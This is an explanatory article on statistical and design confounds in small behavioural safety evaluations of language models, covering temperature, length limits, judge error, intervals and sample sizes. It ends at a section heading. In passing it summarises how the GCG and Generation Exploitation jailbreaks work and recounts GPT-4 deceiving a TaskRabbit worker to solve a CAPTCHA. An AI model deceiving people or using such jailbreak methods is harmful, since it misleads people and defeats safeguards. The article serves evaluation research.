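# Confounds in Small Behavioural Evaluations of Language Models: Length Limits, Non-determinism and Cross-architecture Comparison

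## What a small behavioural evaluation is and how its set-up enters the score

A behavioural evaluation scores what a language model does in response to prompts, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or deceives or flatters the user, whereas an exam in law or mathematics scores what the model knows. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction between propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, and capability, the ability to perform it. A small behavioural evaluation puts a few dozen prompts to two or more models and compares how often each shows the behaviour, usually as percentages. A difference between the percentages may come from the test conditions rather than the models. These conditions include an instruction to be brief, a limit on output length, random sampling, and the software that serves the model.

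### From prompt to label

An evaluation in *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, has a dataset of prompts, a solver that at its simplest calls the model and collects the output, and a scorer that grades it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write much the same sequence as a formula. The response is R = L(P; φ), where L is the system under test, P is the prompt and φ is the configuration, meaning every setting that governs the output. A judge J then maps R and P to 1 or 0. In their paper, J marks successful attacks. In a refusal test, 1 can stand for a refusal, and the refusal rate is the average of J over the prompts. Every score therefore depends on φ and J as well as on L.

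One part of φ is the system prompt, the operator's instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It may set a role, a tone or a list of things to refuse. The serving software joins it to the user's message and passes both to the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

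Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of that token at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model's response to a harmful request can start with one of two tokens. At temperature 1, the token that starts a refusal has probability 0.6 and the token that starts an answer has probability 0.4. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more probable token, which here starts a refusal. If the first token determines whether the model complies, the model complies with this request 40% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0.

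Testers disagree on which temperature to use. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, compared four software libraries that implement the same science test and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, along with different system prompts. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting and ignores any value sent. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that 0.1 is not supported and only the default of 1 is allowed. A tester who tries to run both models at temperature zero can therefore get an error from one vendor and no warning from the other that the setting was ignored.

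Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that each response from the company's Claude models includes a field that records why generation stopped. Possible reasons include the model finishing its answer, the output reaching the maximum number of tokens, and a safety classifier (a filter that works alongside the model) declining the request.

The last part of the set-up is the judge, the person, rule or model that labels each answer, for example as a refusal or as compliance. A rule might search for "I can't help with that". Many testers use a second language model instead. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had a Claude model answer two questions about every response, whether it declines or deflects and whether it gives operationally useful harmful content. A vague or mistaken answer does neither, so whether it looks safe depends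 on which question the tester reports. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing only the wording of the judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points.

### Length instructions and token caps

Testers limit the length of answers in two ways that work differently. One is to put a length instruction in the prompt, such as "Answer in at most 50 words". The model may or may not obey it, and may change the substance of the answer to fit, for example by leaving out warnings, the reasons for a refusal, or the detail that would have made a harmful answer useful. Because a refusal is one of the shortest possible answers, the instruction might also make the model more likely to refuse in borderline cases.

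A token cap stops generation after a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic's reference for programmers describes it as an absolute maximum, which the model may stop short of. The cap does not appear in the prompt, so the model writes as it would without one, and if the answer runs over, the judge sees only the part before the cut. Truncation can remove harmful steps that follow three paragraphs of caution, or a refusal that follows a long preamble. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, this reasoning needs a budget of at least 1,024 tokens and counts towards the cap. A cap of 1,500 may therefore leave a reasoning model fewer than 500 tokens for its answer, while a model that answers directly has all 1,500.

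The two often occur together. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used a cap of 768 tokens and a safety system prompt that included the words "If refusing, be brief", which shortens refusals but not compliant answers. *Single Canonical Prompts* capped its answers at 256 tokens, or about 190 English words. A detailed reply to a harmful request can easily be longer than that.

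### Variation from sampling and from serving

The same prompt can produce different answers even when every setting is fixed. Above temperature zero, this is mainly because the model samples each token at random from its probabilities. Temperature zero removes that randomness, but Anthropic warns that even then the results "will not be fully deterministic". The remaining variation comes from the serving system, the software and hardware that run the model.

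Providers of the same open model also run it differently. Epoch AI lists different inference software, outdated templates for joining the system prompt to the user's message, and different ways of spreading a model over several processors. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers before the output reached the cap, and others applied a lower cap than they advertised.

A tester can estimate sampling randomness by making the same call many times. Repetition works less well for measuring the effects of the serving system, because a faulty template would affect every call made to the same provider in one afternoon. Recording what served the model helps, but the details are not always available. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* accessed its two models through an outside provider and did not record the exact model revision, numerical precision or hardware.

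### Why these evaluations are small

Thousands of prompts would average out much of this variation, but behavioural tests rarely have that many because someone has to write each scenario. A scenario often includes an invented company, a goal for the model and several fictional e-mails. Summerfield and colleagues describe a well-known paper on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, that rests on a single example and presents it only as proof that the behaviour can occur.

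Runs with agents, models that act over many steps with software tools, cost more and fail more often. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Epoch's own comparison of providers averaged four runs instead of the usual 8 to 32, which it attributes to cost. Hand labelling also limits the size of an evaluation. One person can read the 60 answers from thirty prompts and two models in an afternoon, but repeating each prompt ten times under each of four test conditions produces 2,400 answers.

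A single transcript can be enough to show that a model is able to behave in some way, provided that the set-up did not supply the behaviour. The set-up sometimes does supply it. The GPT-4 system card, the developer's report on that model, contains a widely cited story in which GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. Even without such help, one transcript is not enough to compare two models, because a comparison is a claim about how often each model behaves that way.

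### Twenty-four refusals against eighteen

Take an invented case. A tester gives models A and B the same 30 harmful requests under the system prompt "Answer in at most 50 words", once each. A refuses 24 and B refuses 18, or 80 per cent against 60. The obvious headline is that A is the safer model, and it may be true. The same numbers could also come about in other ways:

- Both models refuse about 70 per cent of such requests in the long run, and the draw favoured A that day.
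- The thirty requests happen to suit A. If most of them concern computer crime and A's developer trained hard on that subject, thirty about drugs might reverse the order.
- The 50-word limit pushes B towards curt, compliant answers, and without it B would refuse as often as A.
- The tester left a low token cap in place as well. B tends to explain the background before it declines, and the cut comes first.
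- A declines in stock phrases that the judge recognises, while B changes the subject and the judge marks that as compliance.
- The settings differed after all, because B's provider ignored the temperature or inserted a system prompt of its own.
- Some of the refusals, or some of the answers, did not come from the model under test.

That last explanation is a practical concern with modern products. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers on its recent Claude models that can decline a request before the model produces any output, and that sometimes block harmless requests. If the developer has switched on fallback, another Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's billing guide for one of these models distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, though both return the same stop reason. A customer who wants to know what the product does can treat a block as a refusal,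 but a researcher studying how training affected model A should not count it as A's behaviour.

### Noise, confounds and interactions

Noise is variation that averages out over more prompts or repeats. Chance variation in a model's responses is noise, and putting each request to each model fifty times would remove most of it. A statistical test can assess whether six refusals in thirty is more than noise would produce.

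A confound is a condition that differs along with the thing being compared, or affects the compared models unequally, so that its effect looks like a difference between the models. In *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a 2024 tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Hermann, Hu and Mozer give the example of training Llama 3 further on one dataset and Mistral on another, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data. The same problem arises if a tester runs model A at temperature 0 and model B at temperature 1. More repeats would measure the difference in scores more precisely, but would not show how much of it came from temperature.

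The usual remedy, which Hermann and colleagues also recommend, is to hold secondary conditions constant. That takes care of settings that differ. It does nothing about a condition that is the same for both models and acts differently on each, which is an interaction. The 50-word limit may be one. Two invented outcomes of a rerun without the limit show the difference:

| Condition | A refuses | B refuses | Gap |
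|---|---|---|---|
| With the limit (the tester's result) | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Without it, if the limit affects only B | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Without it, if the limit affects neither | 24 | 18 | 6 |

The tester has only the top row, which is compatible with either of the others. If the limit affects only B, it accounts for the entire gap, even though both models received the same sentence. Identical settings therefore do not guarantee a fair comparison. Whether the limit counts as a confound depends on the question. A company about to deploy one of the models with a 50-word limit can use the result as it stands, because it needs to know how the models behave under that limit. The limit is a confound if the result is reported as "A is safer" without mentioning it, because this attributes the limit's effect to the models.

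Such interactions occur in tests of ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that smaller models' scores fall more than larger models' when a test requires more than the ability it targets, such as producing an answer instead of comparing fixed options. They tested base models, which lack the further training given to chat assistants, and none of the tasks involved refusal. The result makes an interaction between model and length limit plausible but does not establish one.

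Researchers differ over what equal treatment means. *Single Canonical Prompts* gave five models the same system prompt, temperature 0 and the same length cap. *Mood Matters* (2026) capped all responses at 300 tokens but used each model family's recommended temperature (0.6 for Llama-3, 0.7 for Qwen-2.5) and system prompt where these existed. Uniform settings can still affect models differently. Recommended settings are closer to how people use each model, but they vary with the model, and the system prompt bears directly on safety. Tulu-3's prompt describes it as "a helpful and harmless AI Assistant", while Llama-3 gets no system prompt. Settings can also differ by accident. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation*, the software added a directive against extended thinking to the Qwen model's system prompt but not to the other model's, even in the condition without a safety prompt.

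### What "cross-architecture" usually compares

Comparisons like that of A and B are often called "cross-architecture". Strictly, architecture is the design of the network. For example, a dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. Two released models seldom differ only in architecture. Their developers also train them on different text, at different sizes and with different examples of what to refuse, and may add different system prompts and classifiers. The five models in *Single Canonical Prompts* come from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have not published their models' full designs, so an outsider could not attribute a difference in refusals to architecture.

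Developers teach refusal mostly in a late stage of training, after the network has learnt to predict text. If the gap between A and B does come from the models, that stage is a more likely cause than the network's architecture. Testing a claim about architecture requires a matched pair of models, built alike except for the one difference under study.

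## Theory: when two safety scores can be compared and what a small sample can show

A's 24 refusals against 18 make it the safer model only if the counts measure the same thing equally well for both models and the gap is larger than chance would readily produce with thirty prompts. The validity of the comparison comes first, because adding prompts reduces the effect of chance but cannot fix an unsound comparison.

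### What a refusal rate estimates

A trial can't show that a new drug is better than an old one by comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old, however many patients take part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that safety research often makes comparisons of this kind. They focus on the attack success rate of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply where it would normally refuse. This rate is the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak gets the model to answer harmfully. They extend the argument to other evaluations, and a refusal rate has the same form as an attack success rate.

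In their account, a score estimates a quantity called the estimand. Three choices define it: the success criteria, meaning what counts as the behaviour; the distribution of prompts that the claim is about; and the conditions under which the model answers. A tester can only approximate the first two, using the judge for the criteria and the thirty prompts for the distribution.

For models A and B, one reasonable estimand is the probability that the model refuses a request drawn at random from the harmful requests a certain product receives, given one attempt and the 50-word instruction. Others are the same probability without the instruction, or with ten attempts allowed. The result of 24 in 30 may estimate one of these well and the others badly.

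Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. A significance test does not check either one. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim, and *measurement validity* means that the scores measure those estimands accurately.

### One attempt against the best of 392

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. GCG appends a string of characters found by an automated search to the request. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

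GCG got one answer per request. Generation Exploitation got eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The two jailbreaks' success rates therefore estimate different things, and the gap between them does not show which jailbreak is more effective.

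Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 answers per request under each setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. The probability of success fell for many requests, while for others it rose from practically zero to a small value, which can be enough for a success in 49 attempts. A tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that temperature had little effect.

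Allowing repeated attempts could reverse the ranking of A and B. A complied with six of thirty requests, or 20%. Suppose A has a 20% chance of complying with any request, independently on each attempt, whereas B always complies with the same 40% of requests and never with the rest. On one attempt A looks safer, at 20% compliance against 40%. Given ten attempts, a user gets at least one harmful answer from A on 89% of requests (1 − 0.8^10) and from B still on 40%. Both rankings are correct for the number of attempts used, but a report that says only "A is safer" omits that number.

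### How equally safe models can get unequal scores

Even when it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the prompts may misrepresent the intended distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, on which models complied between 31% and 52% of the time without any jailbreak. One was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly allowed in two. Answering harmless requests like the first lowers a model's safety score even though the model has done nothing unsafe.

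The judge is the other weak point. Let α be the true rate of the behaviour, TPR the share of true cases that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of other answers that it labels as cases by mistake. The expected score is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two models with the same α get different expected scores if the judge's error rates differ between them, which can happen even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both. In one worked case from the paper, both models have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of each model's answers. The expected scores are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed harm for the first model and mostly false alarms for the second.

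It takes even less to produce the hypothetical gap between 80% and 60%. If both models actually refuse 80% of the requests, but the judge recognises all of A's refusals and misses a quarter of B's because B changes the subject instead of declining, the expected scores are 80% and 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured attack success fell as answers got longer, and they think a plausible cause is that the judge's errors vary with length. If so, a length limit could change a model's score by changing the judge's errors, even if the model is just as willing to help.

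The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. It advises them to define what they are measuring before they choose a test, and to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may vary if the goal is to find out the best a model can do. However, the document does not cover refusal tests or propensity evaluations, and using the same grader is not enough to make scores comparable, because it can err differently on different models.

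### Error bars on thirty prompts

Now grant that the estimands match and the judge is perfect. What remains is sampling error. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p̂ from n prompts is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The usual formula for error bars rests on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this formula for language-model evaluations, most of which had reported no error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) agrees that error bars are needed but argues against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

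Their evidence is a simulation with known success rates. They drew 100 rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short.

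The formula is least reliable near 0% and 100%, where safety scores often lie. If a model complies with none of 30 harmful requests, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval has zero width, which would imply certainty that the model never complies. If the true compliance rate is 5%, about 21% of thirty-prompt tests will show no compliance, and the interval from each of these tests will miss the true rate. With one to three compliant answers in thirty, the lower limit is negative.

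Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, asks which true rates would make the observed count unsurprising, and uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. With z = 1.96 its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Bayesian alternative first assumes that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After k refusals in n prompts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval runs between its 2.5% and 97.5% points. For a single proportion the two methods give similar results, and standard software computes both.

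| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% |
| 18 of 30 | 42% to 78% | 42% to 75% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% |

When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate can be calculated exactly. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 prompts. Dividing 3 by n, the "rule of three", approximates this bound. A model that complies with one in eleven requests would therefore still comply with none of the 30 in about one test in twenty.

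### Testing the gap between A and B

The intervals for A and B overlap, but two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. It is more direct to calculate an interval for the gap itself. If the tester knows only the totals, the standard error of the gap is √(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.6 × 0.4/30), or 11.5 points, so the 20-point gap has a 95% interval from about −3 to 43. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the normal approximation and tends to be conservative, gives p = 0.16, meaning that if the models did not differ, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six.

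The Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 95% that A's true rate is higher. This is not decisive, because it leaves about a 5% chance that the order is reversed, and a 95% interval for the gap still includes zero. The calculation also assumes that the validity conditions discussed above hold.

Comparing only the totals discards information, however, because both models got the same thirty requests and the tester can compare them request by request. Requests on which both refused or both complied do not help distinguish the models, so the exact McNemar test uses only the discordant ones, where one model refused and the other did not. If neither model is more likely to refuse, each discordant request is equally likely to be one that A refused or one that B refused. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

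The totals fix the difference between the two kinds of discordant request at six, but not their number:

| Only A refused | Only B refused | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.238 |

Every row is compatible with scores of 80% and 60%, but only the top row reaches the conventional threshold of 0.05, and it does so narrowly. If B had refused one more of those six requests, the split would be five to nil and p would be 0.063, so one flip between two runs, or one disputed label, could change whether the result is significant. Readers can't check this from the totals alone; they also need the discordant counts.

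Pairing makes the comparison more precise when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. In Miller's formula, pairing lowers the variance of the gap by twice the covariance between the two models' scores on each prompt, divided by the number of prompts. He calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra answers. In the nine-to-three row, the models agree hardly more often than two unrelated models with the same totals would, so pairing barely reduces the variance.

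How many prompts would have been enough? Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. To detect 80% against 60% with 80% power at the 5% level, an unpaired test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2²,

which comes to about 80 prompts per model. With thirty, the power is roughly 40%, so a tester who looks for a real 20-point gap will more often miss it than find it. The tests that do find it will exaggerate. With thirty prompts, the observed gap has to exceed about 23 points to count as significant, which means that any significant result overstates a true gap of 20.

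The same formula works for paired data if the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences replaces the sum in the brackets. If the pattern in the six-to-nil row held in general, about 31 prompts would be enough. The nine-to-three pattern would need about 71. Halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed. For two models that differ by three points on a paired test, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed.

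### More prompts or more repeats

Repeating the same prompts with a script is an easier way to get from thirty answers to three hundred than writing new prompts. Whether the extra answers help depends on where the variation comes from.

Let x_i be the probability that a model refuses prompt i. A single answer scores 1 or 0, which equals x_i plus a random error with mean zero and variance x_i(1 − x_i). Averaging K independent answers to the same prompt divides the variance of that error by K. It leaves x_i alone, and x_i varies from prompt to prompt. For n independently chosen prompts, the variance of the overall average is therefore

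(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n,

where the between-prompt variance is the variance of the x_i and the within-prompt variance is the average of x_i(1 − x_i). The standard error is the square root. Miller derives this from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity into a part between groups and a part within them.

Suppose a model refuses half of all prompts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The between-prompt variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and the within-prompt variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

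| Design | Answers | Standard error for all such prompts | Standard error for these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, once each | 30 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 30 prompts, 10 times each | 300 | 7.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 30 prompts, unlimited repeats | no limit | 7.3 points | 0 |
| 300 prompts, once each | 300 | 2.9 points | 1.7 points |

With thirty prompts, running each one ten times instead of once reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 7.5. Collecting the same 300 answers from 300 different prompts reduces it to 2.9. Repeating the thirty prompts more times cannot reduce it below 7.3, because the tester may have picked too many easy ones.

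The last column applies when the claim is only about the prompts tested. For example, a company might have thirty requests that its product must refuse, or a tester might want to know whether a software update changed the answers to a fixed list. The choice of prompts then adds no error, so only the within-prompt part remains, and repeated runs average it out.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, bases its advice on the same distinction. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The textbook standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST also demonstrates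 a regression method, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates between-question and within-question variation together. Applied to 22 models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

Testers do confuse variation between runs with uncertainty from the choice of questions. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) ran two tests of reasoning about compass directions up to thirty times per model and computed the range in which the average of a future set of runs should fall. This range measures how reproducible the score is on the same questions, as they intended, but not how uncertain we should be about a model's ability to reason about directions in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises several benchmarks for reporting only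 the spread between runs. If two models with no randomness answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, every rerun will reproduce the two-point lead, but the lead is almost no evidence of which model would do better on a fresh set of questions.

Wang measured both parts, calling them "data noise" (between prompts) and "prediction noise" (within prompts), for many model pairs. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger, especially at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Repeats are therefore more useful than the table above suggests, because pairing cancels much of the between-prompt variation but leaves the randomness of individual answers. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers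 it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so how far the pattern holds for refusals is an open question. It would hold if the models were inconsistent on the same requests, refusing them on some runs and not others. It would fail if each developer had trained its model to refuse different subjects, because the gap between the models would then vary from request to request, and averaging over repeats cannot remove that variation. Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single model's score, which puts the standard error for A and B between 7 and 9 points. The six-to-nil split gives 7.3 points, which is within that range, and the nine-to-three split gives 11, which is above it.

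### Why temperature zero does not fix it

Setting the temperature to zero seems to remove within-prompt variation with less computation. Blackwell and colleagues recommend it, with a fixed random seed, because a stable score then needs fewer repeats. Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at temperature zero.

Miller's argument is stronger for anyone who wants to generalise. If the model above, with refusal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, always gives its more likely response at temperature zero, those probabilities become 1 and 0. The within-prompt variance falls from 0.09 to 0, and the between-prompt variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total stays at 0.25, but repeating prompts can no longer reduce any of it. Wang similarly found that on a code-reasoning test, between-prompt noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and within-prompt noise at 0.8, while the total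 was about the same.

Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change the average. In the earlier example, a model refused a request 60% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature 0. In Blackwell and colleagues' experiments, temperature 0 with a fixed seed raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger test from 55% to 59%. A stable score is useful for checking whether anything has changed, but its stability doesn't make it a more accurate estimate of how a product behaves at its normal setting.

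### A few prompts are not the whole population

Treating a handful of prompts as if they were all possible prompts is an example of what psychologists call the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. One researcher believes that people handle nouns better than verbs, and another believes the opposite, but there is actually no difference. Each tests many participants on a small set of nouns and verbs and gets a significant result for their own theory, because one set happened to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs. Testing more people would make both results more statistically significant, but neither would support a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because each researcher used so few words.

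Ball and colleagues showed that details most people would call irrelevant can change a language model's score. They asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in a list of fifteen items, using a new random list in each of 500 trials. It was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list, and 88.6% when the list came first. The usual margin of error is about 4 points for the first figure and 3 for the second, so either experiment alone would have looked precise. Accuracy also changed when they replaced mangoes and peaches with Airedales and aspidistras, and when they altered the proportion of mangoes. They conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty, because it covers only what the tester varied and leaves out anything else that affects the score.

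The same logic applies to safety tests, although counting fruit is very different from refusing to help with a crime and GPT-4 is an old model. In the running example, the fallacy can occur at two levels, the requests and the wording of the length limit. The thirty requests are a sample of harmful requests, and the calculations above allow for that. But the test uses only one wording of the limit, "Answer in at most 50 words". However many requests the tester adds, the result applies only to that wording, and a claim about length instructions in general needs several.

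### Related prompts and repeated comparisons

Every formula so far assumes that the prompts are independent, but the prompts in a test set seldom are. For example, someone might write six scenarios and five paraphrases of each, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the other four.

A standard correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. For six scenarios with five paraphrases each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the thirty prompts carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Miller instead computes clustered standard errors, which add up the observed covariation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as those that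 treat every question as independent.

Repeated answers to one prompt are also a group. In the example with ten repeats, a tester who treats the 300 answers as independent gets a standard error of 2.9 points, which would be correct for 300 different prompts. The correct figure here is 7.5. The mistake is easy to make because most software will analyse a column of 300 ones and zeros without a warning. A simple remedy is to average the answers within each prompt and analyse the thirty averages. For paraphrases, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, so that all versions of a question stay together. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

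Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are very few groups. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on these errors had less than their nominal coverage on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping achieved nominal coverage at all test sizes.

Comparing more than two models raises the risk of a false finding. Five models make ten pairs. If no two models differed and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in four of them, but the risk is still roughly that large. Holm's procedure limits this risk by ranking the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg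 procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies either correction to all pairs, so users cannot correct only for the pairs that turned out interesting.

Small tests can easily lose significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Six discordant prompts that all favour A give p = 0.031, the lowest p-value possible with six. Even with only two comparisons, Holm's procedure requires the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025. The count should also include unreported comparisons, such as a second judge or a third system prompt that the tester tried and dropped.

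### What a clean result shows about rare harms

Many safety claims rest on a test that found no failures. After thirty answers without a failure, the upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate is valid but of little use if the harm would be unacceptable at a rate of one in a thousand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change one's mind.

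The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model produces the harm at some worrying rate p or at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clean result under the first divided by its probability under the second:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. For 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used test set) and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, which would move someone from 50% to about 43%. Kaur calls the largest shift that a single result can produce within a given testing budget the *evidential ceiling*. Rescoring or regrouping the results afterwards cannot raise it.

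The number of prompts that a clean result needs is roughly inversely proportional to the rate:

| Purpose of the clean result | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance that a model at the worrying rate passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds of the worrying rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

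Kaur takes this as a defence of benchmarks as much as a criticism. For harms at around 1%, 520 clean answers are strong evidence for the acceptable rate. A single harm in 520 answers would also favour that rate, because about five would be expected at the worrying rate, but the clean result is about 1.4 times as strong as evidence. At 0.1% or below, a single harm favours the worrying rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result. Below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean answers cannot halve the odds of the worrying rate. A thirty-prompt test is useful only for common failures. By the same formula, thirty clean answers cut the odds of a 10% rate, as against 5%, about fivefold, but they multiply the odds of 1% against 0.5% by 0.86, and of 0.1% against 0.05% by 0.985.

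Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than bounding one model's. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test. If two models each produce no harmful responses to thirty prompts, that is no evidence that they are equally safe.

These numbers depend on the trials being approximately independent. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card does not give the number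 of harmful responses out of 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

The prompts must also resemble the ones the claim covers. A clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate under another, unless the tester can argue that the two are linked. The harm rate in the formula also depends on both the model and the test procedure. Kaur illustrates this with an invented campaign by skilled attackers that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, nearly as much as they do after 458 clean benchmark prompts when the worrying rate is 1%.

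## Experiments that instruct models to answer briefly

The intervals and tests for A and B don't account for any effect of the 50-word limit, which may change how often a model refuses or how often the judge recognises a refusal. Several research groups have compared answers with and without an instruction to be brief, but most scored accuracy, not refusal.

### How a word limit could change a safety score

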